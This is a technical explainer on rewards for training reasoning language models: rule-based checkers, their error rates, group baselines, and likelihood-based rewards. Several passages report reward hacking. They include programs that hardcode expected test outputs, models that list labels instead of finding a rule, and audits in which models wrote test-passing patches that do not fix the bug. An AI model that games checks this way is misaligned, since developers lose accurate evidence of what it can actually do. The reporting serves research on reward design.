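# Rewards for training language models to reason without a hand-written checker for each benchmark

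## How a language model is trained on right-or-wrong scores

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains large language models to solve problems that take several steps of reasoning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks every attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure makes the right attempts more likely. Developers have used the method mostly for mathematics and programming, where a short program can mark the attempts. Nobody has such a program for essays or medical explanations, and even in mathematics someone has to write and maintain one for each benchmark. Researchers have therefore proposed other ways to compute the reward, which differ a good deal in what they require and where they work.

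### From token probabilities to a score

A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word. Given any text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even a good answer has a tiny probability if it is long. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

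In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

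Developers correct this with further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict given answers token by token. For example, if the stored answer to "What is 15% of 80?" is "12", training raises the probability of "12" after that question. Preference tuning lets the model write its own responses and scores them with a second model that has learned what people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also scores the model's own responses, but it uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*).

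A model being trained to reason writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) before its final answer. Each prompt in the training data has a reference answer, which the procedure treats as correct. A rule-based checker finds the final answer in the response, compares it with the reference answer and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For programming tasks, it runs the code against tests instead. The data rarely contain traces to imitate, so the model has to find useful ones by trial. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) say this is why reinforcement learning became the usual approach.

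In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a source of sampled responses. Write p for the prompt, z for the trace, a for the final answer and π for the policy, whose adjustable parameters are θ. Training tries to maximize the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ R(z, a) ]

The average is over prompts from the data set, traces the policy samples for each prompt, and answers it samples after each trace. If R is 1 when the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, J is the policy's success rate.

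The checker is an ordinary program, so calculus cannot say how a small change in θ would change its verdict. The policy-gradient method gets round this by working with the probabilities of the responses:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R(z, a) − b) · ∇ log π(z, a | p) ]

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this response more likely. The quantity in the bracket, usually called the advantage, determines how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The update makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds the baseline b, and less likely if its reward falls below b. In practice, the trainer averages over a sample of responses instead of computing the full expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, points out that supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula, with stored answers in place of sampled responses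 and a weight of 1 on each.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes generation as a series of choices, one per token, where every choice before the last earns a reward of zero. The single score at the end therefore has to apply to every choice. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the mistake gets the same credit as the correction.

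### The group baseline

Any baseline that does not depend on the response being scored leaves the average update unchanged. A good baseline makes the update much less noisy. The natural choice is the policy's expected reward on the prompt, since a right answer to a problem it nearly always solves provides little information. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate value model to estimate this expected reward, and that model is typically about as large as the policy. Sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them takes fewer resources. Two versions of this group baseline are in common use.

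REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, scores each response against the average reward of the others. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, took the method from work by Kool and colleagues in 2019 and applied it to preference tuning, where it beat PPO on every data set and model they tried. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average. For response i in a group of G:

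RLOO: advantage = Rᵢ − (average of the other G − 1 rewards)

GRPO: advantage = (Rᵢ − average of all G rewards) / (standard deviation of all G rewards)

Suppose the policy answers "What is 15% of 80?" four times. The reference answer is 12, and a careful checker gives the scores 1, 0, 0, 1.

| Final answer | Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
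| 12 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 95 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 12.0 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |

For GRPO, the group average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. Both methods make the two right responses more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

RLOO leaves out a response's own score to keep the baseline independent of that response, but including it does little harm. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that subtracting the full group average gives the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G. In the example, that factor is 3/4, which turns the RLOO advantage of 2/3 into the 0.5 that GRPO has before it divides. Adjusting the learning rate, which scales every update, can compensate for this constant factor.

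Dividing by the standard deviation, however, scales the advantages by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. In the group above, GRPO's advantages are 1.5 times RLOO's. In a group of sixteen responses of which only one is right, they are about 3.9 times RLOO's. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Some researchers regard this as a bias and drop the division. The resulting variant, Dr. GRPO, is the same as RLOO up to the constant factor. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make the updates unstable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use RLOO for nearly all their experiments and describe it as an unbiased version of GRPO.

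Neither version provides a training signal when all the scores in a group are the same. If four responses are all wrong, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. For a prompt with success probability s and a group of G responses, this happens with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight are wasted. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and calculated that 44% of groups are wasted at the common group size of eight. Right-or-wrong scoring has this problem even with a perfect checker, which is part of the appeal of rewards that can take values between 0 and 1.

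Full implementations usually also limit how far one update can move the policy, and they often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy. All the rewards in dispute here can be used with or without these additions.

### Wrong marks and hacked rewards

A checker can make two kinds of error: rewarding a wrong answer (a false positive) or failing to reward a right one (a false negative). In a simple example of a false negative from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the reference answer is "1/2", the response ends in "0.5", and a checker that compares strings returns 0. A false positive could occur if a sorting program failed on lists with repeated entries but the test suite contained no such list.

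One such error changes the advantage of every response in the group. If the checker in the worked example compared strings, it would reject "12.0", and the scores would become 1, 0, 0, 0. The RLOO advantage of the fourth response, which is correct, would fall from +2/3 to −1/3, so training would make it less likely. The first response's advantage would rise from +2/3 to 1, and those of the two wrong responses would rise from −2/3 to −1/3. How often real checkers make such mistakes depends heavily on the checker and the subject.

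What counts as an error also depends on what the designer wants to reward. A lucky guess is a true positive if the reward should only track final answers. Gupta and Joshi note that it is a false positive if the reward should track valid reasoning, and that comparing final answers cannot detect it.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose a programming task has three fixed tests, and one sampled program returns the three expected outputs without doing any computation. It scores 1, its advantage is positive, and the update makes such programs more common. The formula does not distinguish them from programs that solve the task. The typical sign of reward hacking is a training reward that rises while performance on a separate test falls. Verma reports a run in which this continued for 1,302 steps.

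### Reading the results

Comparisons between rewards depend on how the experimenter draws answers from the model. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampled decoding, at the standard setting of temperature 1, draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives the correct answer, "12", a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding is right every time and sampling is right 60% of the time. Training has to sample, because greedy decoding would produce the same response every time, leaving no differences in score to compare within the group.

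Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model, on 0/1 rewards and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The share of problems it solved rose from 17.1% to 42.7% with greedy decoding and from 10.8% to 41.4% with sampling.

The same experiments report perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of about 1.4. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 67 means that the geometric mean was 1/67, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among 67 tokens each time.

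Before training, the Llama model had a perplexity of 67.3 on the reference answers in MATH. Training on 0/1 rewards reduced this to 13.9. Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning traces reduced it to 2.6, but the fine-tuned model solved only 14.4% of the problems with greedy decoding, fewer than before. Perplexity and accuracy can fall together because low perplexity only requires the reference answer to have a fair probability, and a different answer may still be the most probable, so a paper that reports only one of the two measures omits important information.

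### Where the practice came from

The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented recipe for training language models after pretraining. Its developers used PPO to further train a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and instructions with a checkable constraint. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned 0. *Tulu 3* presents the method as a simplification of earlier work, including methods that train models on their own successful solutions or on the results of running code. The gains were modest. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5%.

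DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reported a much larger effect within months. The company started from a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and ran GRPO for 10,400 steps with 16 responses per question. The reward had one part for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its reasoning traces grew much longer during training. The company used no learned reward model for these tasks because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking in long training runs. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on GRPO combined with a programmatic check.

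### What each reward still requires

Pan and colleagues sort rewards by whether a rule, a separate model, or the policy itself computes them. Sorting them by what they require is more useful for someone with a lot of data and no checker.

| Reward | Reference answer | Second model | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Yes, or a set of tests | No | No |
| Likelihood reward | Yes | No | No |
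| Trained verifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rubric marked by a judge | Optional, as an aid in writing the rubric | Yes | Yes |
| Self-generated reward | No | No | No |

A likelihood reward is computed from the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning trace. It needs reference answers but no checker, so it can be tried on any set of questions with written answers, including long answers that no program could mark. A trained verifier is a language model that compares the response with the reference answer, and it may recognize that "0.5" and "1/2" are equal. Some learned reward models score a response without a reference answer.

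Rubrics suit questions that have many good answers. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For example, one criterion might be that a reply about chest pain should advise urgent care. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met. Self-generated rewards need only the prompts. One common form samples a group of responses, treats the most frequent final answer as the reference, and rewards the responses that agree with it. If the majority is wrong, the reward is wrong too, and Gupta and Joshi observe that there is no independent source to check it against.

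## The case for hand-written checkers, and what they cost

Rule-based checkers became standard because they take very little compute to run, need no second model, seldom reward a wrong mathematical answer, and give a policy few ways to game them.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) obtained 307,420 verdicts from four mathematics checkers using only five machines with ordinary processors. A language model needs more compute to do the same job. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a small language model reconsider the answers their checker rejected, which made training take 25.7% longer.

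Huang and colleagues also measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Three widely used checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics. During training, a checker's rewards stayed close to the grades that GPT-4o, a much stronger model, gave to samples of the policy's responses. One would expect this, since persuasive writing has no effect on a program that reads only the final answer.

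DeepSeek was reluctant to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, both because of reward hacking and because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process. The company did use them to score helpfulness and harmlessness, for which it had no rules, but it limited these preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize how researchers report gains from this kind of training, but for evaluation they too prefer programmatic checkers, where available, to language-model judges.

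### How a checker reaches its verdict

A mathematics checker extracts the final answer, normalizes it and compares it with the reference answer. The prompt tells the model to box its answer, so the checker searches for the box and takes what is inside. If it finds no box, the score is usually 0, whatever the response says elsewhere. Normalization is meant to let the checker match equivalent answers written differently, such as a boxed 2/4 and a reference answer of 0.5.

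The boxed text is in LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use for formulas, and LaTeX has several ways to write the same fraction. Normalization removes spaces and dollar signs and converts the variants to one form, here "2/4".

Simple checkers only compare strings, but some checkers have several stages. One in Xin's audit first compares the two strings, which don't match for "2/4" and "0.5". It then converts both to numbers and accepts them if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so this response scores 1. If the numerical test is inconclusive, algebra software tries to show that the two expressions are equal, as it could for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

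For a competition problem, a code checker runs the program on stored inputs and returns 1 only if every output is right and arrives within the time limit. Tasks from real software projects are more complicated. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks. The model receives a project's code and a problem description, and writes a patch. The checker applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Tests that failed because of the problem must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

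Builders of these collections usually accept a task once they have confirmed that the original developers' fix passes and the unrepaired code fails. This shows that a patch can earn the reward, but other correct patches could still fail and wrong ones could still pass.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Whoever writes a checker has to anticipate every format in which a right answer might appear. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure from a test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The usual extraction program looked for fixed phrases such as "So the answer is" and missed answers that were worded slightly differently. When the researchers asked the model to put its answers between tags and loosened the matching rules, the score rose from 62.7% to 70.4% without any change to the model.

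Huang and colleagues measured how many right answers checkers reject. They collected responses to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators. The researchers then calculated each checker's recall, the share of right answers it accepts. The table shows recall on responses from one strong reasoning model, with recall in mathematics averaged over the four sets. Skywork-OR1 is the set on which the checkers did worst. The last column comes from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

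| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Recall, Skywork-OR1 | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

VERL's checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. Some of the rejected answers would be hard to judge with any set of rules. In one case, the reference answer was π/4 and the model gave 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the reference answer was a symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote out the formula.

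Recall was also lower for strong reasoning models than for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that the rules handle badly and only the stronger models solve. If so, a checker that works well at the start of a project will need more rules as the policy improves.

*TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected in one large mathematical data set were correct. The checker rejected these mainly because the response or the reference answer contained ordinary language. This figure is compatible with a recall of 0.86, because it is a share of the rejections, whereas recall is measured over all correct responses. If a policy answers 80% of questions correctly and the checker has that recall, then out of 100 responses the checker rejects 20 wrong answers and about 11 right ones, so about 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

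Even the choice of checker and its settings matters a great deal. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, and counted how many of the rewrites each checker accepted. Every rejection is therefore an error, and nobody has to judge the results. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, and acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The same software library scored 53.8% with one configuration and 79.9% with another, and the two disagreed on about half of the pairs of reference answer and rewrite.

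With the library's default settings, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop or line break after the answer was often enough to cause one. A simple string cleaner did best, although string comparison did worst in the tests by Huang and colleagues. This is probably because more than half of Xin's rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation, which string cleaning handles well, while the answers that Huang and colleagues collected sometimes required algebra to check. Xin's percentages are not error rates for training, because models don't produce all these variants equally often. But they do show that reported accuracy depends on the checker's configuration, which papers rarely mention.

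The audit also found an exception to the rule that mathematics checkers seldom reward wrong answers. The checker with the 0.01% tolerance accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was above 10,000 and none when it was below.

### Wrong programs that pass

Test suites have the opposite weakness, because they try a program on only a few of its possible inputs. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has an average of 3.1 tests per task. An extended version has 105.4. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on the original tests and examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended ones. About 48% were really wrong. The others had failed for reasons that lay in the extended tests, so simply counting failures on a stricter suite would have exaggerated the problem. (What such errors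 do to the trained model is a separate matter, and the damage can be smaller than the error rate suggests.)

Larger software tasks are also vulnerable. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified without solving the problem. It succeeded on 22.4% of them, if success means passing the tests while behaving differently from the official fix. A stronger model succeeded on 57.8%. (The figure of 28.5% in the survey by Gupta and Joshi comes from an earlier version of this audit.)

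Different behavior is not always wrong, however. Only 8.2% of the tasks for the first model, and 21.8% for the second, had a problem description that mentioned the case where the behavior differed. These results also came from deliberate attacks. In the training data for an open coding model, where nobody had asked for wrong patches, a language-model review judged 6.9% of 873 accepted patches to be wrong.

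Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a higher rate in SWE-Gym. They counted a patch as wrong if two language models classified it as incorrect and a script showed that it broke something. A 9-billion-parameter model wrote 1,854 different patches that passed the tests, and 26.1% of them were wrong by this standard. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong by hand. One judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12, so the true share may be somewhat lower. It could also be higher, because the criteria miss patches that are merely incomplete.

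The same audit shows that tests can also reject correct programs, and in SWE-Gym this was the more common defect. The researchers assessed the tests for 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. Some tests, for example, call an internal function that the problem description never mentions, so a model could pass only by guessing its name. Adding one sentence to the description of one task raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. Public sets of programming problems have similar faults. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and code, describes problems whose official solution fails the tests and others whose tests accept incorrect solutions.

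Checkers outside programming can be gamed when they test only a by-product of the right answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule but checks only the labels the rule should predict. Models trained with such rewards sometimes listed the labels one by one without finding any rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The claim that checkers are hard to game is therefore safest for final answers in mathematics, where the checker tests little besides the answer itself.

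### Questions and attempts that go to waste

A developer who relies on checkers has to leave out every question that the checkers can't mark. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on rule-based rewards alone, had limited performance in writing and open-ended question answering as a result. To cover such subjects in the full R1 model, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model on 106,000 labeled ones, although checkers are supposed to make a second model of this kind unnecessary. The low recall in general science suggests that the available rules also fail on many questions that have definite answers.

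Many of the questions that remain are wasted too, because every response in the group gets the same score. If the policy succeeds on a hard question only 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has about a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of containing no success. On average, the policy has to generate about a hundred responses to such questions before one group provides a training signal. Groups of 64 would reduce the share of useless groups to about 53%, but each would take eight times as much compute to generate.

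In SWE-Gym, the 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at 54% of the tasks in the pool. The researchers limited such tasks to 15% of the training set, but 1,475 of 3,840 groups (38%) still had identical scores and contributed nothing to training.

In this training set, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A common remedy is to drop the never-solved tasks on the assumption that they are too hard. Many of them were broken instead, and dropping them would still leave some broken tasks in the set.

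### What it costs to build them

Running a checker costs little, but someone must first collect the problems, find reliable answers or write tests, and correct the mistakes. Building DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 math problems, cost roughly $138,000 and used roughly 127,000 GPU hours, according to *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026). Rajan cites the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, who spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Both figures are for public collections, not the private ones that AI companies pay for.

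### Writing checkers in bulk

Defenders of checkers have a good answer to much of this, which is to write programs that generate problems instead of collecting them one at a time. Such a program, together with its checker, is one kind of training environment. An environment for sorting can produce any number of lists, and its checker needs no stored answers because it can sort each list itself. Some checkers don't have to solve the problem. A Sudoku checker only has to confirm that the completed grid obeys the rules, which is much easier than filling it in and works for any valid solution.

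Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, covering puzzles, mathematical operations, classical algorithms and problems adapted from programming competitions. The model must work out each answer in text, without running code. Every environment has an adjustable difficulty, such as the length of the list to sort. Training starts at the easiest level. Once the model has made enough attempts at the hardest level in use and got at least 90% of them right, the program adds the next level. It drops the easiest levels when the range becomes too wide.

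The adaptive method reduced wasted groups by maintaining the highest share of useful problems, meaning those that produced mixed scores. With a fixed range of easy problems, that share eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered them all. A very wide range kept some useful problems but wasted effort on many that were too hard.

To test the method on other tasks, Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of reinforcement learning on H100 processors. Training it on the 400 environments for about 1,100 more hours raised its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing to train on the original data for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points. In a second experiment, with a model that had not yet done any reinforcement learning for reasoning, training on the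 environments gave scores about 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K. The gains are modest, but they are unlikely to come from practice on similar tasks, because none of the environments imitates the benchmarks.

The variety of environments seems to matter more than the number of problems. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. More environments consistently gave better results, although even one can generate unlimited problems. But each new environment takes more work, because it needs its own generator and checker. The researchers tried having leading language models write these, but the results were unreliable. The questions could be ambiguous, the generators could produce invalid problems, and the checkers could fail on unexpected responses.

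In ReSyn, He and colleagues got further by discarding roughly half of the environments their model wrote. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation", and it wrote eight environments for each. The same model then reviewed the code and the questions and sent faulty environments back for revision. The researchers also removed any environment in which a higher difficulty setting did not make the problems measurably harder. They generated 16,000 training problems from the 418 environments that remained.

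In one of the published examples, the task is to find the smallest sum along a path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The checker computes this sum with a standard algorithm and compares it with the response. The computation is correct, but like many hand-written checkers, this one is too strict about format. It accepts only digits placed directly between two answer tags, so if the right answer were 24, it would reject "24.0" and even "24" with a space in front.

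He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these problems and tested it on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence of transfer than the mathematical gains. Many of the keywords came from showing a language model one problem from each part of BIG-Bench Hard, so the training tasks were not chosen independently of that benchmark. BIG-Bench Extra Hard tests the same skills with harder tasks, and always giving the most common answer for each task would score 13.1% on it. The keywords did not come from the mathematical benchmarks.

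He and colleagues also compared three ways of marking the answers. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard were 75.2% with the model-written checkers, 74.9% with reference answers that the model computed by running code, and 68.8% with reference answers that it reasoned out in text. Most of the advantage therefore came from using code, and little from checking an answer without a reference. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the three methods scored within half a point of each other.

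Bulk generation reduces the work of writing checkers and gives the policy more problems of a suitable difficulty, but it does this by choosing problems that a program can mark. He et al. removed keywords unsuited to rule-based checking, and Zeng et al. leave creative writing and long research tasks to future work. Neither approach helps a developer who already has a million questions with written answers but no program that can recognize a correct reply.

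## The case for the model's own probability of the reference answer

Such a developer can use a likelihood reward, which scores each trace by how probable it makes the reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards reference-dependent because the answer comes from the data, even though the policy supplies the probability.

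### Reading off the probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, describe the most direct version, which they call VeriFree. For each sampled response, the trainer takes four steps:

1. Sample a reasoning trace from the policy.
2. Remove the answer that the policy wrote after the trace.
3. Insert the reference answer in its place.
4. Run the model once over the whole text and multiply the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens.

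The last step, scoring the reference answer, takes little compute. A model needs one pass per token to generate text, because each token depends on the ones before it, but a single pass gives the probabilities at every position in text that already exists. *NOVER* (2025), which describes a related method, reports that this step takes about 5% of training time.

The policy writes its answer between tags, and replacing that answer with the reference answer can change how the opening tag is tokenized, because the tag's last character can form different tokens depending on what follows it. If the policy's output is cut right after the opening tag, the tokens before the new answer may no longer match those the policy sampled. Zhou and colleagues cut one character earlier, and training was unstable when the cut came right after the tag.

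To see why the probability makes sense as a reward, suppose that exactly one string, a*, counts as correct. A checker then gives a sampled answer a the score 1 if a = a* and 0 otherwise. For a given trace z, the expected score is

Σₐ π(a | p, z) · 1[a = a*] = π(a* | p, z)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and every term except the one for a* is zero. The expected score is therefore the probability of the reference answer. Averaging over traces gives

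J(θ) = E[ π(a* | p, z) ]

The model's probability of giving the reference answer is its success rate, which training with an exact-match checker also maximizes. VeriFree replaces the checker's score on a sampled answer with the expected value of that score.

Suppose that after a reasoning trace, the model assigns the reference answer "12" a probability of 0.3. If we sample an answer and score it, the score is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If we use the probability itself as the score, it is 0.3 every time, so its variance is zero.

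Some randomness remains, because the trace itself is a sample. If q stands for π(a* | p, z), the variance of a sampled score has two parts:

Var(score) = E[ q(1 − q) ] + Var(q)

The first part comes from sampling the answer and the second from sampling the trace. Suppose the policy produces two traces equally often, one with q = 0.3 and one with q = 0.9. The sampled score has a variance of 0.24, of which 0.15 comes from the answer and 0.09 from the trace. Reading q directly removes the 0.15. Zhou and colleagues prove that direct reading never increases the variance of the whole update, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, prove the same for updates with a leave-one-out baseline. The variance stays the same if every trace fully determines the answer, because q is then always 0 or 1 and sampling the answer adds no variance.

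Using the probability directly also helps with hard questions, where right-or-wrong scores leave many groups with no training signal. Suppose four traces give the reference answer probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Sampled scores would all be 0 about 92% of the time, so the policy would usually learn nothing from the group. With the probabilities as rewards, the RLOO advantages are about +0.04, 0, −0.01 and −0.03. They are small because both methods produce the same update on average, but VeriFree makes small updates more often than a checker makes large ones.

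### Training the trace and the answer

The success rate is a sum over traces, in which each term is the probability of the trace times the probability of the reference answer after it. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J(θ) = E[ q · ∇ log π(z | p) + q · ∇ log π(a* | p, z) ]

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient. It makes a trace more likely in proportion to q, the probability that the trace gives the reference answer. The second term is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, also weighted by q.

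Zhou and colleagues subtract the RLOO baseline from q in the first term only. The reference answer comes from the data, not the policy's samples, so a baseline in the second term would bias the update. Removing the baseline lowered their smallest model's final accuracy by more than 3 points.

The weight on the second term matters when a trace is wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that ends with 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Some earlier methods give the second term a fixed weight of 1, so they train the model to write "6" after reasoning that led to 7. In VeriFree, "6" has a low probability after such a trace, so the term has little effect. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fixed weight encourages poor reasoning, but they did not test this separately.

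### VeriFree against a trained verifier

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models on verdicts from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that another group had fine-tuned to compare answers. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two multiple-choice benchmarks covering many academic subjects.

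| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Trained verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

The two methods differ by at most 1.3 points, and VeriFree needs no second model in memory. During training, the 8B model's average probability for the reference answers had a correlation of 0.82 with its MMLU-Pro accuracy, so the reward was at least a useful signal.

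Other groups got less favorable results. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran VeriFree's published code on Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting model averaged 49.4% on seven benchmarks, against 52.0% for a model trained with the verifier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. VeriFree averaged 44.9% and 48.4% on six benchmarks, both about 3 points below the verifier. It was also no faster, taking 58.7 hours for the 4B model against 57.5 with the verifier. Both groups were proposing rival methods, so they had less reason to tune VeriFree carefully.

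Xiao and colleagues also tried plain exact matching, which scored 46.5% and 49.5%, higher than VeriFree. In theory, the two methods have the same objective and VeriFree has less noise. VeriFree beat exact matching by 5.0 and 3.8 points when the training questions came from mathematics. Answer length may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues kept only very short answers, while Xiao and colleagues describe no such limit for their general questions, and a product of many token probabilities is sensitive to changes in any of them.

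### Averaging the token probabilities

Yu and colleagues designed their reward, also called RLPR, to address this fragility. They compare two sets of probabilities for a three-token reference answer, (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). Existing likelihood rewards score the two quite differently, even though only the first token's probability changes, by a small amount that could come from something as minor as a synonym.

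| Quantity | (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) | (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Logarithm of the product | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Perplexity | 5.4 | 3.2 |

The product is five times as large in the second case, while the mean barely changes. RLPR uses the mean and subtracts a baseline of its own. If pₜ is the probability of the reference answer's token t, and the answer has |a*| tokens, then

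r = (1 / |a*|) · Σₜ pₜ

reward = r − r₀, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here r₀ is the same mean when the model answers without reasoning. Subtracting it is meant to separate the trace's contribution from how easy the answer was to guess.

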